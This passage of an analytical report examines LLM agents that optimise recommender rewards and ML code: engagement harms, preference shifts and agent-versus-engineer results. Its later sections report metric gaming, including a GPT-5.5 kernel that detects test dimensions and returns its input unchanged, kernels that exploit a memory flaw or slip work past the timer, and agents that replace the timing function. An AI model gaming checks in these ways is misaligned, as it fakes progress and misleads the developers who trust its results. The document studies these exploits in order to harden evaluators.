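4. The company's instructions leave room for several rewards that do about equally well on every listed measure but treat users differently.

It follows that when the agent's choice goes live, it settles part of a value judgement that no person has made.

In reply, the developers mainly dispute the fourth premise. At YouTube, people still choose the live metrics, rank them by importance and set the guardrails. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend more of their time on guardrails, ethical constraints and long-term vision. On this view, the optimiser may change the reward, but only as a means to ends that people have chosen.

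The reply has some force, because the old process was not especially thoughtful either. Engineers tried out formulas and kept those that did well in A/B tests. However, an engineer who adds a term to a reward usually has some idea of what it will favour, and a colleague can ask about it. People ran roughly one to ten experiments a week on YouTube's ranking model, and the agents run about a hundred, so there is less time to ask about each one.

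The reply's success depends on how complete the list of measures is. Suppose a video service tracks return visits, watch time and survey satisfaction, with guardrails on complaints and loading time. An agent writes a reward that makes the feed more absorbing late at night. Return visits rise by 0.05%, and watch time and average satisfaction also rise because most people like the new feed. Complaints and loading time don't change. But one user in fifty now sleeps forty minutes less on weeknights, which the service doesn't measure.

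A conscientious reviewer would approve this change, because nothing on the list measures sleep. People chose the metrics, but nobody decided that the extra visits were worth the lost sleep, so the fourth premise holds here. A guardrail on late-night use would have caught the problem, but somebody would have had to anticipate it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar case on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to sleep. It applied the bonus to a random 10% of users and stopped applying it to each user once they had been shown one such clip.

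The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign. The platform treats total engagement as its central business metric, and by that metric alone the campaign was a success. It counts as a failure only because of its purpose, which is why the researchers measured late-night use separately.

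### What engagement rankings favour

Research on Twitter, now X, has provided some of the best evidence on how engagement differs from what people say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

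The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17 SD. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers slightly preferred the ranked ones overall (0.06 SD), but they preferred the recent ones when the tweets were political (0.18 SD). Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking.

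Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by what users say they want, picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards opponents about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones removed most of this drawback. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a real service might get better results. The audit also captured a single moment, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects.

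In early 2018, Facebook changed what its ranking system aimed at, with good intentions. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and considered how the people involved were connected, according to a report carried by the television station KEYT. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pointed to research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for users' wellbeing. According to an internal note from 2019, the metric had quickly helped with the company's engagement problem.

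The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained less favourable internal documents, in which Facebook's researchers wrote that the change was making the feed "an angrier place" and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told the company they had been forced to "skew negative". In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades.

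Both accounts may be right, since posts can become angrier without changing how much people dislike each other. The evidence of harm is internal research and complaints, some from publishers that had lost traffic. But the complaints describe an effect that an ordinary A/B test would largely miss, because a political party's angrier posts reach users in both the test and control groups. Facebook's executives also chose this aim themselves, which makes it harder to blame automation for any harm.

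Three recent experiments changed the feeds of real users:

- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts on X up or down during the 2024 US election campaign.
- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people in 2023 to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one.
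- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some favoured posts likely to appeal to both political sides, and one added news from credible sources.

Polarisation in the table means hostility towards the opposing party. A degree is one point on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and duration | Political attitudes | Use |
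|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529, one week | 2.5 degrees colder | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic | 1,206, seven weeks | Views 0.12 SD more conservative, polarisation unchanged | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
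| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | 3,759, seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, averaged | 9,386, six months | Polarisation down 0.03 SD | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

The participant numbers include the control groups. All the effects are small, and there are contrary findings. In earlier experiments with Meta during the 2020 election, researchers switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer like-minded sources, and none of these changes measurably affected polarisation. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect on wellbeing, and users of the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences. In a controlled experiment outside any live service, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in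 Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation.

The results of Piccardi and colleagues bear most directly on the fourth premise. Their two feeds had opposite effects on how people felt about their opponents, but the usual engagement measures did not change detectably. An optimiser with only those measures would have had no good basis for choosing between the feeds. But with 1,256 participants, the study could not have detected a difference of 0.05%. YouTube can detect a difference that small, and its agents would select whichever feed scored higher. The rise in X use under the alternative rankings suggests that this won't always be the more divisive feed.

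### Feeds that change what people want

A recommender can raise engagement by finding videos a user already likes, or by changing what she likes. In an invented example, a user always gives 6 points of engagement to a chess video. She starts by giving 4 to a drama, but each drama she watches raises that score by 1, up to 10. A recommender that maximises engagement on the next video alone shows her chess every time and collects 60 points over ten videos. One that maximises the total over ten videos shows her only drama, which earns less at first but collects $4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 79$ points.

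No one has to intend this. The recommender only needs to predict that showing drama leads to more engagement later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose measuring how much of the engagement depends on the change in taste:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the video chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences she would have had after a change that the developer considers harmless. The simplest choice for $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her original preferences. Under those, ten dramas would have been worth only 40 points, so $D = 79 - 40 = 39$, while $D = 0$ for chess. Subtracting half of $D$ from the recommender's score leaves 59.5 for drama, just below the 60 for chess.

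This version would also penalise a recommender that introduced someone to jazz. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest a second baseline, which is how the user's preferences would develop if the videos were chosen at random. Even with this baseline, $D$ can be high for changes that people welcome, and the researchers treat a high $D$ as a reason to investigate.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted one did so less. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The simulated users followed a formula from earlier research, so these results show that the problem can arise but not how common it is. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet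 measured how far undesirable shifts occur in practice.

YouTube's ranking model estimates the long-term value of an ordering of videos, so it could have the same incentive, depending on how far ahead it estimates. The reward-writing agent could also introduce this incentive, because a reward that gradually makes people want more of what the service offers will look better after some weeks of live testing, even if the ranking model considers only the next video.

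Researchers have observed lasting effects in live services but haven't been able to show that a recommender increased engagement by changing users' preferences. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. They argue that people keep following these accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed, which would explain why switching it off changed so little. Users who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't record. A shift in political views also doesn't show that users became easier to engage.

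Luo and colleagues believe that the sleep campaign revealed existing preferences. They think the platform had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them, and that the boosted clips supplied the missing data, which led the recommender to show more celebrity content. The effect is surprisingly large, however, given that only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the 14.75% increase in late-night viewing is an average over the whole treatment group and came entirely from the extra reminders, each additional person reached would have added about 90% of an average user's late-night viewing, after a single boosted clip of less than thirty seconds.

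A platform can hardly tell a discovered taste from a new one using usage logs alone, because people watch more celebrity videos afterwards in both cases. It could learn more by asking a random sample of users, outside their feeds, to choose from the same list of videos before and after such a change. Users with an undiscovered taste for celebrities would already pick those videos before the change, while users who had acquired the taste would pick them only afterwards.

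## What automated search finds that engineers miss

YouTube's agent took two weeks to tune four reward settings that had defeated engineers for several months. Cases like this make it sound as if program optimisers notice things that people can't, but engineers can miss an improvement for quite different reasons:

1. They never looked for it, because they had no time.
2. They looked for it and didn't find it.
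3. It depends on several settings at once, so each part of the change looks useless when tested alone.
4. Nobody in the field had thought of it.

Most documented cases are improvements that nobody had time to look for.

### Improvements nobody had time to try

Gao and colleagues report that one round of work on an advertising model at Meta takes a senior engineer days to weeks, so engineers have tried only a small share of the possible pairs of model and technique. A-MLE applied known techniques to some of the models on which they had not been tried. For example, it tried self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data, on at least eight models. On most of them, its candidate passed human review without rework.

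Pan and colleagues write that engineers also rarely revisit a model's configuration after launch. RecEvolve's largest gain came from weighting training examples by watch time, a technique YouTube's engineers had described for a ranking model in 2016. Wang and colleagues write that the settings of YouTube's update rule had stayed the same because tuning them took a lot of resources. The agent replaced the rule with RMSprop, another textbook method.

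Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent edit his code for training a small language model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said he hadn't found these changes by hand, though he had probably never tried so many in such a short time.

Agents can also find plain mistakes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, an agent called Station discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings. Human contributors had missed this for months, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

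### Settings that only work together

If each of YouTube's four reward settings had five plausible values, there would be $5^4 = 625$ combinations. An engineer who starts from the current values and changes one setting at a time needs only 17 tests. This method reliably finds the best combination only if the settings don't interact. For two changes $A$ and $B$, the interaction is

$$I = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(0),$$

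where $f$ is the model's score with the changes in brackets and $f(0)$ its score with neither. If $I = 0$, the two gains simply add up. If $I$ is large, each change can make the model worse on its own while the two together make it better.

Trip.com's agents probably found a change that helps only in combination with another, since their new architecture needed a lower learning rate to do well. An engineer who had tested the architecture without lowering the learning rate would have dropped it.

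Pan and colleagues argue that people easily overlook interactions between a model's architecture and its other settings, but their figures don't show such an interaction. When RecEvolve combined extra layers with a new watch-time weight, NDCG rose by another 0.64%, a benefit they call "orthogonal". That means the two changes helped independently, so an engineer could have found them one at a time.

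Interactions among the four reward settings may explain why YouTube's engineers failed to tune them by hand, but Wang and colleagues don't publish the settings' values, so outsiders can't check this. They also compare the agent only with manual attempts, not with Bayesian optimisation, which YouTube had used on an earlier ranking formula. The result is therefore good evidence that systematic search beat tuning by hand, but much weaker evidence that the search needed a language model.

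### Ideas new to the field

Program optimisers have clearly found new results in mathematics, where AlphaEvolve improved several published bounds and anyone can check a new bound against the old record. There is less evidence that they have found new ideas for online services. YouTube's gated path resembles a published design, and the Borg heuristic is a new formula for the familiar aim of using cores and memory evenly. YouTube's "actively engaging" signal might be new, but the published code doesn't show what it measures.

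Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, looked for new ideas more systematically. They gave language models and human experts the same machine-learning research problems, then used another language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions:

- "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe.
- "Composed" submissions combined known components.
- "Modified" submissions changed the structure of a known component.
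- "Invented" submissions contained a component found nowhere in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A few days on one graphics processor may be too little for either people or automated search to produce a new idea.

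METR classified 77 records set in the NanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026, and found that a third of those set since January 2025 were based on ideas invented in the competition. Four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and none of them was based on such an idea. This is weak evidence that agents are less original, because four records drawn at random from those set since January 2025 would include no invented ideas about 20% of the time.

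No published case shows beyond doubt that an optimiser working on a large online service found an idea new to the field. If an optimiser has found one, the company may well have kept it secret.

### YouTube's agents and its engineers

On average, the changes by YouTube's agents beat 73% of the previous six months' manual launches on the metric for their own part of the site, but only 64% on the YouTube-wide metric.

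If agents and engineers were equally good, both figures would be around 50%. Wang and colleagues list seven changes by agents on the watch page. If the averages cover these seven, chance would typically move the averages by about 11 percentage points. The 64% could therefore be due to chance, but the 73% probably reflects a real difference. Two of the seven changes only made training faster, which counts against the agents in this comparison. But the manual launches may also include repairs and cost savings that nobody expected to raise the metric.

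The difference in speed is much larger. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, while people run at most about ten. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at one to ten hours for people and zero for the agents. The zero can't include the time people spend building the system, suggesting research ideas or reviewing live results. At a hundred experiments a week, the six-month language model bill of $20,000 comes to about $8 per experiment, excluding the cost of training.

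### What the record of past trials adds

The agents' experiment journal seems to matter more than any single clever proposal. Besides removing the history altogether, Wang and colleagues tried shortening it and changing its order, with six runs for each variant. They report the loss as a normalised score,

$$z = \frac{L - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\mu$ an average loss and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The seven scores add up to almost zero, so $\mu$ is presumably the average over all variants. Lower is better, and a score of −0.84 means that the loss was 0.84 standard deviations below average.

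| What the agent had | Average score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, best trials first | −0.84 | −1.70 to −0.01 |
| Only the five best trials | −0.72 | −1.49 to 0.05 |
| Full history, but no expert role | −0.52 | −1.43 to 0.38 |
| Full history in order of time | 0.06 | −0.93 to 1.05 |
| Only the best trial | 0.11 | −0.76 to 0.98 |
| Full history, smaller model | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.05 |
| No history | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.16 |

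Only the intervals for the smaller model and for no history lie entirely above that of the full system, so the other differences are less certain. Sorting the history improved the average by 0.90, with a margin of error of about 1.3, and the five best trials alone did almost as well as the full history. These results only weakly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a full, sorted history is better than an unsorted or shortened one. Since $\sigma$ is unpublished, the scores don't show how large the improvements were in practice.

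All six runs in which the model had no history produced similarly poor results, probably because it kept suggesting textbook settings. When it was given a history, some runs did far better than others, so a developer who runs such a search only once may get one of the worse results.

Past trials don't always help this much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method and problem. One method, which asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs, did so on six. YouTube's agent probably had more to learn from past trials because it had to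 choose the learning rate itself, whereas many of the programs in this comparison search for good numbers when they run.

### Where the search runs out of ideas

RecEvolve stopped making progress after its fortieth idea, which Pan and colleagues call an "ideation plateau". They suggest that such systems explore a given space well but struggle to make larger conceptual leaps without people.

The paper doesn't report how many attempts the plateau lasted, which matters because RecEvolve had already had stretches without a major gain, such as between runs 6 and 18. If one run in five succeeds, roughly the rate up to run 40, about 11% of successes will be followed by at least ten failures in a row.

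A clearer weakness is that RecEvolve tends to retry failed ideas. The system kept a record of past trials, but the agents proposing ideas didn't always draw the right conclusions from it. A human researcher would rarely return to a failed idea unless something relevant had changed.

YouTube's agent kept making small numerical changes until engineers told it to try bolder ones. METR saw similar behaviour in 2026, when an agent using GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the speedrun code, most of them variations on a few settings.

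METR explains such plateaus by comparing agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. Agents find the easy improvements faster and more cheaply than people do, but further effort gains little once those are gone. If this is right, a company's first automated search on a service will bring the largest gain, and later searches will bring little until the company uses a better language model or widens the search.

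Both remedies have some support. In *TasteVal*, 21% of runs with GPT-5 still improved their result after 30 of the 40 hours of computing time, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1. People can also widen the search. On one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

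### People and agents on equal budgets

The agents in YouTube's comparison ran far more experiments than the engineers, so it doesn't show which would find more with the same resources. No known published test on a live service gives engineers and agents equal budgets, but researchers have run such tests on other machine-learning tasks.

In *TasteVal*, 24 experts and 20 language models worked on eight problems, with at least two experts on each. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor, within 120 hours overall. Experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. This separates good judgement from fast programming. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how long each side needed to reach the same score:

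$$M = \frac{\text{computing time the best expert needed}}{\text{computing time the model needed}}.$$

The strongest model, Opus 5.5, had an $M$ of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is roughly equivalent to achieving in 17 hours what took the best expert 40 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The result is impressive, especially because it compares the average of six model runs with the best expert on each problem. But the problems came with a fast and accurate score, which ranking teams don't have for user satisfaction. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, the $M$ of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score visible, so the test can't show whether the model or the experts would do better without it.

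Models also checked results less carefully. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. In a live service, this would fill the list of candidates with changes that scored well by chance.

METR (2026) compared the cost of people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from a language model suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of additional speed. METR then gave each agent a record set in March 2026 as a starting point and up to $10,000 for model use and computing time.

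Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have paid for a speedup of about 4%. The agents were ahead of the human estimate only on budgets up to $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These limits depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would have been better value throughout the run.

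The competition's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data.

Agents do worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a six-day study in which an agent based on Opus 4.8 worked on the same open problems as two human research teams. The agent did a lot of sound engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use. In one case, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course, although it had 110 hours left.

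Redesigning a ranking model falls somewhere between these tasks. The agent gets a quick score for each candidate, but the score is only a proxy metric.

### Why published successes look better than typical results

Companies choose which projects to publish, and few will write a paper about an optimiser that found nothing. Even the published accounts leave out many failures, such as YouTube's unsuccessful live tests. The speedrun's public record doesn't show how many attempts agents made before setting a record or how much computing they used.

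Agents also try more ideas than engineers do. Suppose both have equally good ideas, whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best of five ideas will then have an average effect of $1.2\sigma$, and the best of a hundred will average $2.5\sigma$. A company with accurate measurements benefits from the extra attempts, but the larger effect is not evidence that the agent has better ideas.

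When measurements are noisy, part of the apparent gain is luck, as it is among the winners of many A/B tests. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress in METR's speedrun test, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their programs again. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem when language models designed programs to answer competition maths questions. Programs chosen after three evaluations scored lower when the researchers repeated the test ten times, and these programs did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among several answers.

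People also contribute more to some successes than it appears. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles into a square include expert hints about which arrangements work well. The system reached its best published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plainer description of the problem.

Finally, any new effort looks good when it starts from neglected code. Karpathy's agent gained 11% on code that one person had mainly tuned by hand. METR's agents used newer models but gained at most about 1.5% on the speedrun code, which dozens of contributors had been speeding up for almost two years. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differed and earlier agents had already improved the speedrun code slightly. Still, a company that reports a large gain on a model nobody had touched for years should also report what its engineers, or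 a conventional tuner, could have achieved from the same starting point with the same budget.

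## Changes that raise the score without improving the service

A program optimiser keeps whichever version of the code scores highest, and sometimes the highest score comes from a flaw in the evaluator. RecEvolve found such a flaw in its own evaluation at Google, and agents that speed up code find such flaws often.

### What counts as metric gaming

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, give an example of metric gaming, in which a score rises without the improvement it should measure. They asked language models for a faster kernel for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The standard test draws its inputs between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed the test with a measured speedup of 374 times.

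Gaming differs from an ordinary bug, which the score doesn't reward. A kernel that mishandles empty inputs may still win because it is fast, but not because of the mistake. Gaming also differs from overfitting, where a program suits particular test cases and does worse on new ones of the same kind, as the training objectives in *EvoRank* did. The ReLU kernel isn't overfitted, because it would pass any number of new tests drawn from the same range. A real gain on a badly chosen metric isn't gaming either. For example, a ranking model may get people to watch for longer when they would have preferred something else.

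Some researchers use narrower definitions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the measuring mechanism. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, and records ambiguous cases separately. Such definitions suit research on how agents behave, but a company deciding whether to deploy a change mainly needs to know whether the gain is real, whatever the agent's purpose.

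Gaming needs no intent, because selection alone can produce it. Suppose a candidate's score is

$$S = V + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the true improvement, $B$ the amount by which the evaluator overrates this kind of program, and $\varepsilon$ chance. The optimiser sees only $S$, so its winners tend to have a high $V$ but also a high $B$ and a lucky $\varepsilon$. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

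Testing more candidates makes it more likely that the search will find a shortcut that raises the score without improving the service. If one candidate in a thousand contains a shortcut that outscores every program without one, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ candidates is $1 - 0.999^n$. That is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve service allows up to 100,000 candidates in one experiment. Once a program with a shortcut enters the database, its high score also makes it a likely parent for later programs.

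### RecEvolve's smaller batches

RecEvolve cut the number of examples in each training batch from about 8,000 to 1,000 during an exploratory session, separate from the 41 runs that improved Google's retrieval model. The proxy metrics rose. Pan and colleagues explain that a smaller batch makes the task easier because each correct video competes only with the others in its batch.

Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, gives the formulas needed to estimate the effect. If a random wrong video outranks the true one with probability $p$, and there are $m$ wrong videos, the true video's rank is

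$$r = 1 + \text{Binomial}(m, p),$$

which averages $1 + mp$. With only one relevant video, NDCG is $1/\log_2(r+1)$. The table assumes $p = 0.001$ and the same model in both columns.

| | Batch of 8,192 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong videos per true one | 8,191 | 1,023 |
| Expected rank of the true video | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Average NDCG | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.999 |

NDCG more than doubles, although the model is no better at finding videos. In a full catalogue of ten million, the true video would rank about 10,000th, where no user would see it. The table only illustrates the mechanism, because Pan and colleagues don't report how much their score rose, and popular videos appear in real batches more often than in a random draw.

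People noticed the exploit and restored the earlier code, but Pan and colleagues don't say what revealed it. RecEvolve's thresholds for secondary metrics would have helped little if those metrics were recall and mean reciprocal rank (the average of $1/r$), which the team also tracks. Both depend on the same ranks as NDCG, so they would have risen with it. But AUC wouldn't have changed, because it measures how often the true video scores higher than a single random wrong one.

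A fixed evaluation set would have prevented the problem. Every model would have been tested on the same users, the same correct videos and the same wrong candidates, stored where the training configuration couldn't affect them. Changing the batch size would then have affected only the training.

The set of items being ranked also has to be large enough. In Rendle's example, a catalogue contains 10,000 items, and each of five test cases has one correct item. System A always ranks it 100th. System C ranks it second in one case and much lower in the other four. C has the higher NDCG when the whole catalogue is ranked, 0.208 against 0.150. But if each correct item competes with only 99 random wrong ones, A scores 0.724 and C only 0.460. An item ranked 100th out of 10,000 has, on average, only one of the 99 above it, so A appears to rank the correct item near the top.

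*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) found such a reversal on real data. One model's recall was 8.1% higher than another's in a full ranking but 4.7% lower with 100 sampled items. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling, or correcting for it where it is unavoidable. But full ranking can take a lot of computation. A single test on one of the datasets in *Widespread Flaws* involves 887,369 lists of 172,756 items each, or about 153 billion scores. If that is too much, a developer can compare the true item with strong competitors instead of random ones, which brings the result closer to that of a full ranking.

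### High learning rates in short runs

Another, milder problem with RecEvolve was that it consistently favoured very high learning rates, up to 3.0, when Pan and colleagues allowed only a few training steps per candidate.

A simple model of training shows why. Suppose the error starts at 1, each step removes a share $\eta$ of what remains, and random variation in the data adds a permanent error of $\eta$. After $t$ steps, the error is

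$$(1-\eta)^t + \eta.$$

After 20 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.22, and a rate of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.83. After 1,000 steps, the errors are 0.10 and 0.01 respectively. A developer who stops the test after 20 steps will choose the rate of 0.1, although its error after 1,000 steps is ten times as large.

This is closer to a badly chosen metric than to gaming, because the high rate does give the better model after 20 steps. Pan and colleagues checked their early short runs against full training runs of two million steps. Such checks can reject a candidate that does well only in short runs, but they can't recover a good one that started slowly and never got a full run.

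### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into faster kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that the company claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times. It also reports that some of the kernels a Twitter user examined were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

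*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a later statement in which the company blamed "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" for letting some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads its "output" from memory that still holds the right answer.

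*Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that when Sakana's researchers later retested the kernels and excluded the contaminated tasks, the average speedup on 200 KernelBench problems fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. The remaining gain is still useful, but it is only about a quarter of the original. Some of the exploits had produced fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Outsiders also found a flaw in the evaluation of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system that trained a language model to write faster kernels. Users on GitHub noticed that a kernel could postpone its computation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. In both cases, outsiders could find the problem because they had access to the code, which they lack for most optimisers inside Google and Meta.

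### How often current models game speed tests

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models in May 2026, with five attempts per problem and no feedback between attempts. By the standard method, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. After two corrections, the average fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch.

The first correction concerned TF32, a PyTorch mode that makes matrix multiplication much faster with negligible loss of accuracy. One line of code turns it on, but the standard baseline leaves it off, so a kernel that merely uses TF32 looks like a large improvement. This problem had little to do with gaming. The second correction added hidden tests that used the original inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed the ReLU shortcut.

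The new baseline alone affected the results on 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone on 11.6%, and both on 2.4%. Some kernels failed the hidden tests because of numerical errors, so even the 14% of problems that those tests affected is not a rate of gaming. Three of KernelBench's 250 problems are badly designed because the correct answer is zero for every input. Meta's claim that KernelEvolve passed all 250 includes these three.

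After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models independently read the code of each kernel and agreed that six were suspicious. Zhang and colleagues confirmed four of the six as gaming. Those four are less than 1% of the 453, but the figure excludes any exploits that one or both models missed. When the researchers removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and generated new kernels, the four exploits disappeared.

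Agents that can submit repeatedly have more opportunities to find flaws in the scoring. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems from real AI models, reports that some agents moved work to where the timer didn't measure it, some computed an answer once and returned the saved copy in every timed run, and others replaced the timing function.

Models also game tests when they speed up ordinary software. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined solutions to GSO, a benchmark of 102 optimisation tasks from popular Python libraries. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The models in that study are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

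Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured how much better evaluators help. One language model looked for exploits and another repaired the evaluator, while a check confirmed that honest solutions still passed. The researchers then told stronger models to cheat:

| Benchmark | Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
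|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7's own ideas | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own ideas | 39% | 17% |

The models were told to cheat, so the table shows how easily the evaluators can be gamed, not how often models game them unprompted. The KernelBench tasks in this experiment all use the same evaluator, so one repair protects all of them. Terminal Bench has many different tasks, each with its own tests. A company that optimises many services, each with its own evaluator, will probably get results closer to those on Terminal Bench.

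### Evaluators that are harder to game

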